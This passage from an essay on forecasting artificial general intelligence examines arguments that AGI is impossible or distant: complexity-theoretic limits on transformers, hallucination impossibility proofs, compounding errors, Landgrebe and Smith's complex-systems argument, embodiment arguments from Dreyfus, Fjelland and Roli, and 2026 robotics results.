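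Researchers already knew in 1969 that layered networks could compute exclusive-or, but they had no good way to train them. Backpropagation, the method that eventually caught on, became widely known only in 1986. A forecaster in 1969 would therefore have been right to dismiss the theorems as irrelevant to neural networks in general, but badly wrong to expect useful layered networks by 1975.

### Transformers that answer at once

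A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It produces each new token by running the text through a fixed number of layers, which is called a forward pass. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel, so the number of layers limits how many operations a forward pass can perform in sequence, however long the input is.

*The Parallelism Tradeoff* (2022), by William Merrill and Ashish Sabharwal, made this limit precise. It showed that if a transformer's numerical precision grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, circuits of a fixed depth can do everything the transformer does in one pass. The circuits use "and", "or", "not" and "majority" gates, and the number of gates grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. Complexity theorists call the set of problems that these circuits can solve TC0.

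Suppose five cups stand in a row and somebody reads out a long list of swaps. A person with a pencil can update the order after each swap, but a transformer that answers at once has to process a list of any length in the same few layers. Tracking the cups is almost certainly outside TC0, and so is deciding whether a network of one-way streets leads from one place to another. Neither is certain because, as Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) point out in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, nobody has proved that TC0 is smaller than P, the class of all tractable problems.

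The limit depends on the model answering immediately. Most current language models can first write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and read them back as they go. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyzes how much this helps. The table combines its results with later ones that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey.

| Steps written for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
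|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 |
| About log n | Little or nothing more |
| About n | Any task that needs a fixed number of memory states, including the cups |
| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |
| Unlimited | Anything that any computer can compute |

In the proofs, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which has a head that reads and writes symbols on a long tape. Each new token records one step of the machine. To find the symbol now under the head, the transformer adds up the head's past movements to get its position, finds the last step at which the head was there, and looks up the symbol written then.

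In November 2026, Le, Pavan and Vinodchandran showed in *A Tight Hierarchy for Chain of Thought* that any reasonable limit on a transformer's chain-of-thought steps excludes some problems that a slightly higher limit would make solvable. For an input of length n, any reasonable limit r(n) of at least n steps, and any ε > 0, some problem can be solved in about r(n)^(1+ε) steps but not in r(n). For example, transformers can solve some problems in about n^1.01 steps that none can solve in n. The proof starts by supposing that the extra steps add nothing. Adding blank symbols to the input then shows that the same would be true of the next higher limit, and the next, until two very different limits would allow transformers to solve the same problems. This contradicts an older theorem that computers can solve more problems when they have more time.

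Engineers can also avoid a proven limit by changing the model's design. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (2026) reports that sending the input through the same layers repeatedly makes a transformer more powerful, much as extra depth does for a circuit.

Optimists can read too much into these results as easily as sceptics can. The results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them, and the constructions use an idealised form of transformer attention. Merrill and Sabharwal add that running a large model for a polynomial number of steps probably takes too much computation to be practical. Kolaitis and Sengupta say that a central challenge is to connect such worst-case theorems to the behaviour of trained models.

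### Hallucination Stations

Sikka and Sikka (2025) apply a limit of this kind to commercial AI agents in *Hallucination Stations*. A transformer needs roughly N²·d operations to process N tokens, where d is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. A small Llama model, for example, performed about 109 billion operations on any 17-token input. Sikka and Sikka infer that if a prompt contains a task needing n³ steps or more, where n is less than N, a language model or an agent built on one "will unavoidably hallucinate". They count a lucky right answer as a hallucination too.

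The formal core is the same older theorem about time, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns published in 1965, and nobody doubts it. The bridge premise is that the model can perform only N²·d operations, but a model repeats its computation for every token it writes, so a longer answer uses more computation. Results on chain of thought show that, with enough written steps, an idealised transformer can solve any problem in P, including those that need n³ or n¹⁰ steps.

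Some of the paper's examples fail even without written steps. Multiplying two n-by-n matrices in the ordinary way takes about n³ steps, but a prompt that spells out both matrices contains at least 2n² numbers, so N² is at least 4n⁴, which is more than n³. Another example is checking that a route through 20 cities is the shortest possible. Sikka and Sikka count about 10^17 candidate routes, but a standard exact method from the 1960s finds the shortest without trying them all. It needs about 20² × 2^20, or 420 million, basic steps, far fewer than the Llama model's 109 billion operations. The operation count therefore doesn't rule out the model finding the route, though the model may still be unable to use its operations that way.

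Sikka and Sikka say that "intuitively" they don't expect reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought, to escape this limit. One of their reasons is that each step still has the same limited complexity, which is true but doesn't limit what many steps can do together. Their better reason is that the allowance of reasoning tokens is much too small for many complex tasks, but this is a practical limit that developers can raise by paying for more tokens. They also concede that several models working together "can obviously achieve higher abilities", and they mention composite systems as a remedy. An agent that writes a program and runs it is such a system. Tasks that need exponentially many steps remain infeasible at large sizes, as they are for people and every other computer.

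### How errors compound

A more intuitive argument is that long tasks must fail because small errors add up. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, popularized a version of it in 2023. If each step goes wrong with probability e, and one wrong step ruins the task, then n steps all succeed with probability (1 − e)^n. At 99% success per step, the chance of completing the task falls to 50% at about 69 steps and to 37% at 100 steps.

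By the same formula, the 50% point is about 0.69/e steps, where e is the error rate per step. Halving e therefore roughly doubles the 50% point, which is about 138 steps at 99.5% accuracy per step. The argument sets no minimum for e. If errors are constant and independent, a system that completes 69-step tasks half the time can complete only one step with 99% reliability. A milestone that requires dependable, unattended work may therefore arrive well after the 50% point reaches the length of the task.

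The formula also assumes that errors are never repaired. People make mistakes in far more than one step in a thousand, but they still finish books and bridges because they check their work and correct it. If a system with a 1% error rate tries each step three times and takes the majority answer, and its errors are independent, the error rate falls to about 0.03%. The length of task it has a 50% chance of completing then rises from 69 steps to about 2,300. The gain is smaller when the same mistake recurs in every attempt, or when there is no way to compare answers.

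### The Illusion of Thinking

Sikka and Sikka cite an experiment by Apple as support. In June 2025 Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can be made harder in small steps. In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, ferrying pairs of people across a river and rearranging blocks. The experimenters compared versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's model with and without reasoning, and gave each model 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt.

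The versions without reasoning did as well or better on easy puzzles. The reasoning versions did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, and the accuracy of both fell to zero on hard ones. Claude with reasoning almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but almost never solved it with ten, which takes 1,023. As puzzles neared the difficulty at which accuracy fell to zero, the models began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. Giving them the solution procedure barely helped.

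Alex Lawsen, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, replied within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*. Lawsen later explained that the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes, but some of its points are correct. The river puzzle cannot be solved with six or more pairs and a three-person boat, and Apple had scored the models' failures on those versions as errors. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, and they wrote correct ones in under 5,000 tokens.

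The reply doesn't explain every failure. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, a 13-disk solution would exceed the 64,000-token limit, but a ten-disk solution would fit easily. Claude also failed the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in only 11 moves. That looks like a real weakness, perhaps because the puzzle is rarer in training data than the Tower of Hanoi.

Compounding errors can explain the sharp collapse on the Tower of Hanoi, because the number of moves roughly doubles with each added disk. A model that gets each move right 99.5% of the time would solve five disks 86% of the time, seven disks 53% of the time and ten disks less than 1% of the time. The collapse therefore needn't mean that the model has met a barrier.

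In November 2025 Meyerson and colleagues tested the remedy in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. They gave each move of a 20-disk puzzle to fresh copies of a small, cheap model and had the copies vote until one answer was far enough ahead. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The experimenters had supplied the strategy, so the test covered only execution, but the models in Apple's experiment had failed at execution even when they had the procedure.

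By 2026 leading models routinely worked as agents that write and run code, and such an agent can solve a large Tower of Hanoi puzzle with a short program. That doesn't show how far the same model would get by writing out every move, or how well it would do on an unfamiliar river-crossing puzzle. These questions hardly matter for most milestones, because employers let their staff use computers.

### Proofs that hallucination is inevitable

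A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024), in *Hallucination is Inevitable*, proved that every language model must hallucinate on some possible questions. The proof lists all the models a computer could run, then defines the "truth" so that its answer to question 1 differs from model 1's, its answer to question 2 differs from model 2's, and so on. Every model on the list is then wrong on at least one question, and a refinement of the proof makes each model wrong on infinitely many.

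The proof is hard for a forecaster to apply because it defines the correct answers so that the models get them wrong, whereas the boiling point of water doesn't depend on what a model outputs. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't explain errors on problems within a model's computational abilities, which are the errors users mostly complain about. A model can also be wrong on infinitely many questions and still be wrong very rarely. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) showed that with enough good training data, the probability of meeting a question the model gets wrong can be made as small as one likes.

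Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved a more informative, quantitative bound in 2024. If a model is calibrated, meaning roughly that its probabilities match the frequencies in its training data, it must hallucinate about arbitrary facts that no pattern could reveal, such as strangers' birthdays, at a rate close to the share of those facts that appeared only once in training. If a fifth of the birthdays appeared only once, the rate is around a fifth. But the theorem applies to a model that always answers from memory. A system can instead look the fact up or admit that it doesn't know, and Kalai, Vempala and colleagues later pointed out that a database that replies "I don't know" to any question it has no answer for never hallucinates. Such a database is not very useful, so the practical problem is how much usefulness a developer gives up for each error avoided.

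Karpowicz (2025) states that trade-off as a theorem in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*. He models an answer as the outcome of an auction among a network's components, each with partial knowledge. When the components compete over a fact they all hold, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: being truthful, adding no unearned confidence, keeping every relevant component involved and giving the best available answer. The obstruction disappears when the components don't compete. Karpowicz states that the theorem establishes excess confidence, not falsehood, since an overconfident answer may still be right.

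Errors can be "inevitable" whether their rate is one in ten or one in a billion. Few milestones require a rate of zero, so a forecast depends on how high the rate is.

### Whether a new paradigm means a long wait

Scott Alexander (2026) argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* that even if language models can never become AGI, AGI isn't necessarily far away, because the new design it requires might arrive soon. He estimates the wait with Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will probably last about as long again as it already has. If the present is equally likely to fall anywhere in the gap between two major advances, and t years have passed since the last one, the chance that the next comes within x years is x/(t + x).

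The transformer was nine years old when Alexander wrote, so the rule gives a 50% chance of a comparable advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as modern deep learning, which he dates to 2010, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. The chance within ten years is 53% for an advance like the transformer and 38% for one like deep learning. He thinks these advances may come sooner, because the number of researchers has grown and AI can increasingly help them. He also expects companies to exploit a new design quickly, because most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building larger systems, and the computing power for that now exists.

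Lindy's Law gives only rough forecasts. Alexander's list of landmarks has nothing between 1967 and 2010, so somebody who applied the rule in 1976 would have given the same 53% chance of a new landmark within ten years, but the next one came 34 years later. Under the rule, the chance of a wait that long was about one in five. Far fewer people were working on neural networks then, and their computers were far weaker.

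A better reply is that AGI may need several advances rather than one. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* lists six problems: hierarchical planning, continual learning, learning from video, data efficiency, generalisation and reliability. The same writer's *AI won't achieve general intelligence through scaling* (2025) adds that nobody has a particular reason to expect the missing knowledge soon, and puts the chance of AGI by the end of 2032 below one in a thousand. If each of the six problems independently had a 53% chance of being solved within ten years, the chance that all six would be solved in that time would be about 2%.

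That calculation depends heavily on the assumption that the remaining problems are independent. The transformer improved translation, summarising, question answering and programming together, though researchers had treated them as separate problems, and one advance in continual learning might well improve data efficiency and reliability too. The estimate of one in a thousand also rested partly on the claim that language models had never produced a correct new idea in any field, which mathematical results from 2026 have refuted. A commenter on *Foom and doom 1 brain in a box in a basement* suggests that cheaper computing and more research, leaving language models aside, justify at most about 25% for AGI within ten years. Alexander's 53% falls to about the same figure if a new advance has an even chance of being enough. A forecaster who wants to go much lower has to argue that the remaining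 problems are numerous and separate, which a theorem about transformers can't show.

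## Arguments from complex systems and from the body

Landgrebe and Smith argue that no program can reach AGI, whether it is a transformer or some other design. They hold that computers can only run mathematical models, and that nobody will ever obtain an adequate model of human intelligence. Several philosophers and biologists reach similar conclusions from the fact that people have bodies, needs and a life among other people. None of these writers has a theorem that directly limits what machines can do, so their arguments depend almost entirely on their bridge premises.

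### Landgrebe and Smith's premises

Jobst Landgrebe is an AI entrepreneur with a background in medicine and biochemistry, and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Landgrebe and Smith (2025), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, the second edition of their book, kept the core argument of the 2022 edition. William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at Smith's own university, reconstructed that argument from the first edition. Simplified from Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, it goes like this:

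1. Human intelligence comes from the brain, which is a complex system.
2. The only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the brain's cognitive system in software, and this takes a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. Nobody can model a complex system well enough to predict its behaviour.
4. Therefore nobody can engineer a machine with human-level intelligence.

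Landgrebe and Smith use "complex" as a technical term, in contrast to "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, as Newton's equations capture the orbits of the planets. A complex system evolves, its parts interact in ways that depend on context, energy keeps it away from equilibrium, and the range of states it can take changes. The weather and the economy are common examples, and the brain is a plausible one.

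The third premise is harder to assess, because the book comes close to defining complex systems as systems that nobody can model predictively. If that is the definition, the premise is trivially true, but someone must then show that the brain is complex in this sense. Rapaport points out that the complex systems textbook Landgrebe and Smith cite describes such systems as "algorithmic" and rejects the idea that they are incomprehensible.

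*Your Book Review* (2023), a reader's review of the first edition, quotes the book's definition of AGI. A machine qualifies if it equals human intelligence or if it copes with the problems of the human world about as adequately as people do. A machine could meet the second condition without emulating a brain. Landgrebe and Smith don't think machines will come close to meeting either condition. According to the University at Buffalo, they say nobody can engineer a machine that rivals a crow's cognitive performance.

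### Ergodicity

The formal core of the argument is about ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if averaging one case over a long enough time gives the same result as averaging over all possible cases. In symbols, the time average (X1 + X2 + … + XT)/T approaches the expected value E[X] as T grows. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, so one case may be a poor guide to the others.

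Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters, in which a fair coin toss each round multiplies a player's wealth by either 1.5 or 0.6. The average growth factor across players is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05, a gain of 5% a round. But if a player wins as often as they lose, their wealth is multiplied by a geometric average of √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949 a round, a loss of about 5%.

After two rounds, players who started with $100 have $225, $90, $90 or $36, and each outcome is equally likely. The average is $110.25, but three in four players have lost money. After 100 rounds, a few enormous winners pull the average above $13,000, while the median player has about 52 cents and only about 14% of players are ahead.

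Yet this non-ergodic process is very easy to model. Two multipliers and a fair coin describe it completely, and a program could infer them from a single unlucky player's records. Non-ergodicity therefore doesn't by itself put a process beyond mathematics or machine learning. Landgrebe and Smith say that the example doesn't generalise to real complex systems, which lack its regularity. But then their conclusion depends on the claim that human behaviour has too few recurrent patterns to learn, which doesn't follow from the definition of ergodicity. As Guerzhoy pointed out in objecting to the Ingenia theorem, human behaviour is full of patterns.

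### From ergodicity to machine learning

Developers train a model by reducing its average error on a set of examples, and they use that average to estimate its error on new cases. Statistical learning theory supports this estimate if the examples and the new cases come from the same fixed distribution. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life always produces cases from outside the training distribution, so even excellent scores in training and testing guarantee nothing about future performance.

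The argument is correct that a model trained on past data isn't guaranteed to work after conditions change. A program that learned to forecast airline bookings from the years before 2020 would have failed badly once the pandemic began. But even without a guarantee, a model can do well on new cases if what it learned still holds for them, just as a child who learned to add with apples can add coins. A system can also take in information after training, by reading today's news or by trying something and observing the result. Researchers have to measure how well a particular system copes with a particular change, because the theory doesn't settle it.

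### Universal approximation and simulated brains

Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith often appeal to the universal approximation theorem, which George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik, Maxwell Stinchcombe and Halbert White proved in 1989. For any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any margin of error, some neural network with one hidden layer stays within that margin of the function across the whole set. If intelligent behaviour is a function from what people perceive to what they do, a large enough network could represent it.

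Landgrebe and Smith accept that networks have enough capacity, but argue that training on finite data may never find the right network, that real situations keep falling outside any bounded set, and that there may be no stable function to approximate. The point about training is correct, and the same caveat applied to the theorems about what transformers can compute. The point about stability is weaker, because one unchanging function can give different answers to the same question if its input includes the person's whole history. For example, someone may answer a question differently on Tuesday because they remember being asked it on Monday. A language model already works a little like this, since its reply depends on the entire conversation so far.

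A deeper objection comes from physics. In 1985 David Deutsch proposed what is now called the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle, that a universal computing machine (in his version, a quantum computer) could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If it is true and the brain is such a system, a computer could in principle simulate a brain and do whatever it does.

Landgrebe and Smith reply that the principle is a conjecture, not a theorem. They also say it does not affect their claim, because they argue that the necessary model cannot be obtained, not that it cannot be computed. They add that even an exact simulation of one brain would follow only one course of life and could not predict an open environment.

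The point about unobtainable models probably rules out copying a brain particle by particle within any period forecasters care about. But it has little bearing on the methods AI companies use, because nobody measured a brain to train a language model. The remark about predicting the environment seems irrelevant, because an exact simulation of a good accountant would do accounts as well as the accountant does, though neither could predict the economy.

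### Known methods and perfect models

Rapaport separates two claims that he thinks the book mixes together. The "Epistemic Cannot" is that no currently known mathematical method can model complex systems, and the "Logical Cannot" is that no method ever could. Landgrebe and Smith assert the second, but Rapaport thinks their evidence supports only the first. Their own example of a mathematical impossibility is the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will ever stop. No program can do this, because assuming that one could leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith derive no contradiction from the assumption that somebody has modelled a complex system. They write that such systems don't meet the conditions for "any known type of mathematical model".

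They exclude unknown types by arguing that the missing mathematics would have to go further than calculus did, and that the physicists Richard Feynman and Werner Heisenberg thought such an advance impossible. "We are not holding our breath," Smith said in the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher* (2022). Rapaport answers that no hunter-gatherer could have imagined calculus either. He also gives a small example of an incomplete list in the book, which states that there are three types of computable logic. Rapaport names three more, including one that researchers at Smith's university had studied for about 40 years.

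The weaker claim would still matter a great deal to forecasters. If known methods could not come close to AGI, and the missing mathematics were as great an advance as calculus, AGI would be very unlikely within ten years. But a claim about known methods should be tested against what those methods have achieved. Engineers have trained networks that are working models of much of human language, without anyone writing down equations for language. Landgrebe and Smith count these as partial models, but the results of 2026 show that partial models can do a great deal.

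Rapaport's other main objection is to the second premise, that engineers have to emulate the brain. He distinguishes emulation, which reproduces how a system works in detail, from simulation, which reproduces only what it does. AGI needs at most a simulation, and it doesn't have to simulate any particular person. Human abilities vary widely, and a machine only has to fall somewhere within that range. This matters because complexity mainly limits the prediction of individual cases. A weather model can't predict whether it will rain in Vienna on a given day next year, but it can still simulate realistic weather for that day.

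In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith argue that the mind needs the whole system, because intoxication and brain disease can impair it by disturbing only part of that system. This is good evidence that a brain needs its parts, but it doesn't follow that a different kind of system needs the same ones. Rapaport quotes the computer scientist Edward Fredkin as saying that we can fly even though we still don't understand feathers.

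Despite these objections, Rapaport is not optimistic about current methods. In 2023 he thought that ChatGPT only appeared to understand language, and he expected progress to require combining statistical learning with explicit reasoning. He disputes the claim that AGI has been proved impossible, but leaves open how long it will take.

### People also learn from a limited past

The statistical part of the argument does badly on the proves-too-much test. A person's experience is a finite sample of the past, and evolution shaped the human brain in environments that no longer exist. Nothing guarantees that the future will resemble either. If the lack of a guarantee made it impossible to cope with new situations, people couldn't cope with them, but they do.

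Landgrebe and Smith's claim that the brain needs no preparation for such situations is hard to accept as it stands. A newborn cannot cross a road, and adults can do so only after years of practice. Adults also respond badly to many surprises, such as stock market crashes and new diseases. Rapaport argues more generally that people also act on partial models of the world and often get things wrong. AGI would therefore not need perfect models to cope as well as people do, and people would also fail a test that required coping perfectly.

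A defender could reply that a computer has to rely on a model, whereas the brain is itself a complex system and reacts directly, without one. This would explain why the argument applies to machines and not to people, but it requires a further premise, that only a complex system can cope with complex surroundings. An aircraft's autopilot is a modest counterexample. Turbulence is one of the simplest complex systems in Landgrebe and Smith's book, and they say that nobody can compute its flows. Yet an autopilot keeps the wings level in turbulence by measuring the aircraft's tilt and correcting it many times a second, without predicting the air. Human life demands far more than level flight, but forecasters can't tell from the argument at what point feedback and approximate models stop being enough.

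### A prediction about fresh tests

Landgrebe and Smith make the testable prediction that machines will fail on tests whose tasks are continually renewed, kept out of the training data and hard to optimise for. They write that machines will not cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material".

Taken literally, the prediction has already failed. Almost any question of a paragraph or more is a sequence of tokens that no training set contains, and chatbots answer such questions constantly. Open problems in mathematics are an even cleaner test, because there is no known solution that could have leaked into the training data, and AI has now solved several famous ones. Landgrebe and Smith themselves acknowledge that models achieve "measurable, if more modest" results on tests that resist contamination (the presence of test questions or answers in the training data).

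A more charitable reading of Landgrebe and Smith is that machines will perform worse as tasks move further from the training data, and will stay well below people. A test of this would need to specify in advance where the tasks come from, which people to compare the machines with and how large a gap counts as failure. Landgrebe and Smith specify none of these. Once these were fixed, a gap that stayed wide for years while scores on older tests kept rising would support their view, and a gap that closed would undermine it.

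Landgrebe and Smith grant that flaws in existing tests do not prove their thesis. A forecaster who learns that a test overstated a model's ability should lower their estimate of what current models can do, and perhaps of how fast they are improving, but this gives no reason to raise the probability that AGI is mathematically impossible.

### Dreyfus on skill and background

Embodiment arguments begin with things people do almost without thinking, such as reaching for a cup. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972), argued that such skills underlie all intelligence. Learner drivers follow explicit rules, slowly and awkwardly, until the body takes over. Dreyfus thought experienced drivers had acquired something more flexible that nobody could write down as rules, and were not still following the original rules unconsciously.

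Dreyfus regarded perception as a bodily skill too. The haze on an apple's skin may look like moisture to people who believe the apple is fresh and like dust to people who believe it is wax. Somebody who sips milk while expecting water tastes neither for a moment. In each case, a sense of the whole determines how the details appear. Dreyfus thought that a digital computer had to work in the opposite direction, building the whole from details that a programmer had defined separately.

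Dreyfus also used the body to explain how people recognise what is relevant. In *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, Dreyfus (2007) returned to his example of betting on horses. Normally only the horse's age, its record, the jockey and the competition matter, but an allergy to goldenrod or a quarrel between jockey and owner could decide the race. A program that stores millions of facts needs rules for finding the relevant ones, then further rules for choosing among those rules, and so on without end. Dreyfus argued that people avoid this regress because their needs and past experience make some features of a situation stand out. *The Current Relevance of Merleau-Ponty's Phenomenology of Embodiment* adds that culture contributes, since people see a mailbox as a place to post letters only if they have learned to use one.

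Speech recognition is a good test of Dreyfus's argument because he chose it as his most striking example. In 1972 he wrote that nobody knew how to begin building a versatile machine that types what people say, and that further progress was unlikely. Ordinary phones can now take dictation. But the technology that succeeded supports part of his diagnosis, because it learns from examples and uses the surrounding words to interpret each sound, instead of applying handwritten rules to separately defined sounds. Dreyfus was largely right about such rules, but wrong to think that a digital computer could do nothing but apply them. Language models are also fairly good at recognising relevance without having bodies, though they presumably learned this from text written by people who have them.

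Dreyfus's conclusion changed. In 1972 he ruled out any digitally programmed robot, "even one on wheels which can operate manipulators", but he saw no reason in principle why an artificial agent made of sufficiently humanlike components couldn't work. By 2007 he took seriously a computer model of brain activity by the neuroscientist Walter Freeman. He still objected that the program would also need a detailed model of a body "very much like ours", with its needs, pleasures, pains and cultural background, and he thought such a model had no chance of being built. This objection is much closer to a practical limit than to a limit in principle.

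### Fjelland on causal knowledge

In *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized*, Fjelland (2020) tries to revive Dreyfus's argument about rules, which neural networks had weakened. Much human knowledge is tacit, meaning that people have it but can't state it. For example, cyclists keep their balance by steering through a series of small curves, but hardly any of them know that, for a given angle of imbalance, the curvature has to be inversely proportional to the square of the speed. Fjelland concedes that AlphaGo, which beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, showed that computers can handle tacit knowledge, but he thinks they can do so only in an idealised world like that of a board game.

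Fjelland's main argument is that computers can't acquire causal knowledge because they can't intervene in the world. Correlation runs both ways, so it can't show which of two things causes the other. To find out, somebody has to change one and see what happens to the other. His example is Google's attempt to track influenza through people's searches. In 2013 its model estimated twice as many doctor visits for flu-like illness as the US health authorities did, probably because it had partly learned to detect winter.

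But interventions don't require a human body. A software agent that changes one line of a program, runs it again and compares the results has carried out an experiment. A system can also learn from other people's experiments by reading about them. One of Fjelland's own examples shows that a careful comparison may help identify a cause even without an experiment. In London around 1850, the physician John Snow found 315 cholera deaths per 10,000 households among customers of one water company and 37 among customers of another. Snow hadn't assigned any household to either company, but the difference was still evidence that the water was spreading cholera.

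Fjelland's evidence about chatbots is out of date. He asked a program called Mitsuku whose hand he would be holding if he shook its hand. The program called the question dumb and couldn't explain why, though any child could have. But Mitsuku relied mainly on handwritten rules, the method Dreyfus had criticised in 1972, so this exchange is weak evidence about systems that learn. Current language models can easily explain why the question is odd.

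### Roli and colleagues on new uses for things

Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, offer an argument that would apply to every algorithm. It concerns affordances, the opportunities and obstacles that surroundings present to a creature with goals. An engine block belongs in a car, but it can also serve as the chassis of a tractor, a paperweight or a holder for wine bottles, and its corners can crack coconuts. Roli and colleagues argue as follows:

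1. General intelligence requires the ability to discover and exploit new affordances.
2. Nobody can list all the uses of an object in advance, and nobody can deduce one use from another.
3. An algorithm can only make deductions within a set of categories that its designers have fixed, explicitly or implicitly.
4. Therefore no algorithm can discover truly new affordances, and none can be a general intelligence.

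An earlier paper, *The World Is Not a Theorem* (Kauffman and Roli, 2021), defends the second premise by arguing that set theory doesn't apply to affordances. According to Roli and colleagues, organisms escape the limit because they build and maintain themselves, which gives them needs and therefore goals of their own. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) makes the same contrast between living things and algorithms.

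The premise that nobody can list all the uses may well be true, but it doesn't show that an algorithm can't find a use when it needs one. Nobody can list all the sentences of English either, and programs still write new ones. Roli and colleagues would call such sentences new combinations of old elements, not true novelty. By that standard, a person who cracks a coconut on an engine block may not produce true novelty either, because they probably already know that the block has hard corners and that hard corners break shells. Roli and colleagues accept that a program with those facts could deduce the use, and language models have absorbed a huge number of such facts.

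Roli and colleagues anticipate the reply that neural networks form their own categories. They answer that designers still choose the data and the function that training maximises, so those choices implicitly set the limits. But natural selection also imposed a standard of success on organisms, and organisms still came to pursue goals of their own. Roli and colleagues also claim that an AI system's actions never arise from the "historicity of internal organization". A commenter on *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World* objects that a language model has exactly this kind of history, in the weights that training gave it and in the text of the current conversation.

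For forecasting, a concession by Roli and colleagues matters more than any of these objections. They admit that if no experiment could distinguish true agency from an algorithm that mimics it, their argument "may be of no practical importance". They reply that their account explains organisms better, which may be so, but a milestone concerns what a system does, such as keeping accounts, and not whether it wants anything. They also allow that algorithms might achieve "quite impressive and general abilities" without being AGI in their sense.

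### Which machines the arguments exclude

The arguments differ most in what they imply about robots.

| Argument | Programs without a body | Robots controlled by a digital computer | Machines with living or lifelike parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landgrebe and Smith | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded, because they think nobody can engineer life |
| Dreyfus in 1972 | Excluded | Excluded | Possible in principle |
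| Fjelland | Excluded | Not clearly excluded, if they could grow up in a culture and act in the world | Not discussed |
| Roli and colleagues | Excluded | Excluded | Left open |

Roli and colleagues imagine a robot that has to open a coconut using only an engine block. It might bump into the block and register that it is hard and sharp, but it wouldn't identify that property as relevant and the block's position as irrelevant. A solution may take several steps, none of which looks like progress until the last one succeeds, so the robot has no score to improve along the way. They conclude that it could succeed only by luck or with knowledge that somebody had programmed in. But a robot whose controller has learned about nuts and hard edges from human writing would start with some relevant knowledge.

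All four arguments rule out programs without a body, but such programs have produced most of AI's recent successes, including those in mathematics. For milestones that people can reach at a desk, having a body has so far mattered much less than these writers expected.

### Robots in 2026

In 1972 Dreyfus repeated a rumour that an elaborate robot arm, built at MIT by 1965, had still not been programmed to move. In November 2026 Google DeepMind reported in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success in a proof of concept. This is strong evidence against the view that digitally controlled robots can't acquire useful manual skills. It is much weaker evidence about general ability, because production lines are orderly and the task was known in advance. The failure rate is also high for a factory.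 If the figure applies to each part, a robot that handled 500 parts in a shift would fail about 20 times.

The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis tested something closer to general ability in *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). It had general-purpose language models control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Dreyfus held that abstract intelligence grows out of bodily skill, so on his view a system that acquired language first should have had little chance of controlling a body. But failing 39 of 100 episodes is a poor record, and a simulation leaves out much of what makes real objects hard to handle, such as wear, dirt and sticking parts.

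Neither result tests Roli and colleagues' claim that robots can't improvise. A fair test would give a robot an unfamiliar problem and a collection of objects meant for other purposes, with no hint about which to use, and compare its success with people's. Ideally the objects would be invented for the test, because the published examples of the engine block and the coconut could be in the training data.

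City streets are a better test of Landgrebe and Smith's argument than a factory, because other people keep creating situations that nobody planned. Rapaport quotes them as saying that self-driving cars need reliability that only mathematical proof can provide, and replies that what matters is whether the cars have fewer serious accidents than human drivers. The robotaxi company Waymo has no such proof, but in an analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026, it found that its cars were involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers (Fortune, *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans*, 2026).

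Waymo's cars still have trouble with unusual situations. On 11 November 2026 California barred them from freeways after several drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Landgrebe and Smith would expect failures of this kind. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and its cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The cars evidently don't need an adequate model of everything around them to be safer than people on most trips, though they may need human help with the rest for some time. A forecaster should therefore treat a milestone that includes unsupervised physical work in unfamiliar places as harder to reach than one that covers only desk work.

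## The record of claims that machines could never do something

If impossibility claims nearly always fail, a forecaster has a reason to doubt a new one before examining its premises. It is harder to determine how often they fail than it seems from popular histories of technology, which are full of experts who called something impossible shortly before somebody did it. One reason is that later retellings made several famous claims broader than the originals.

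### Flight and atomic energy

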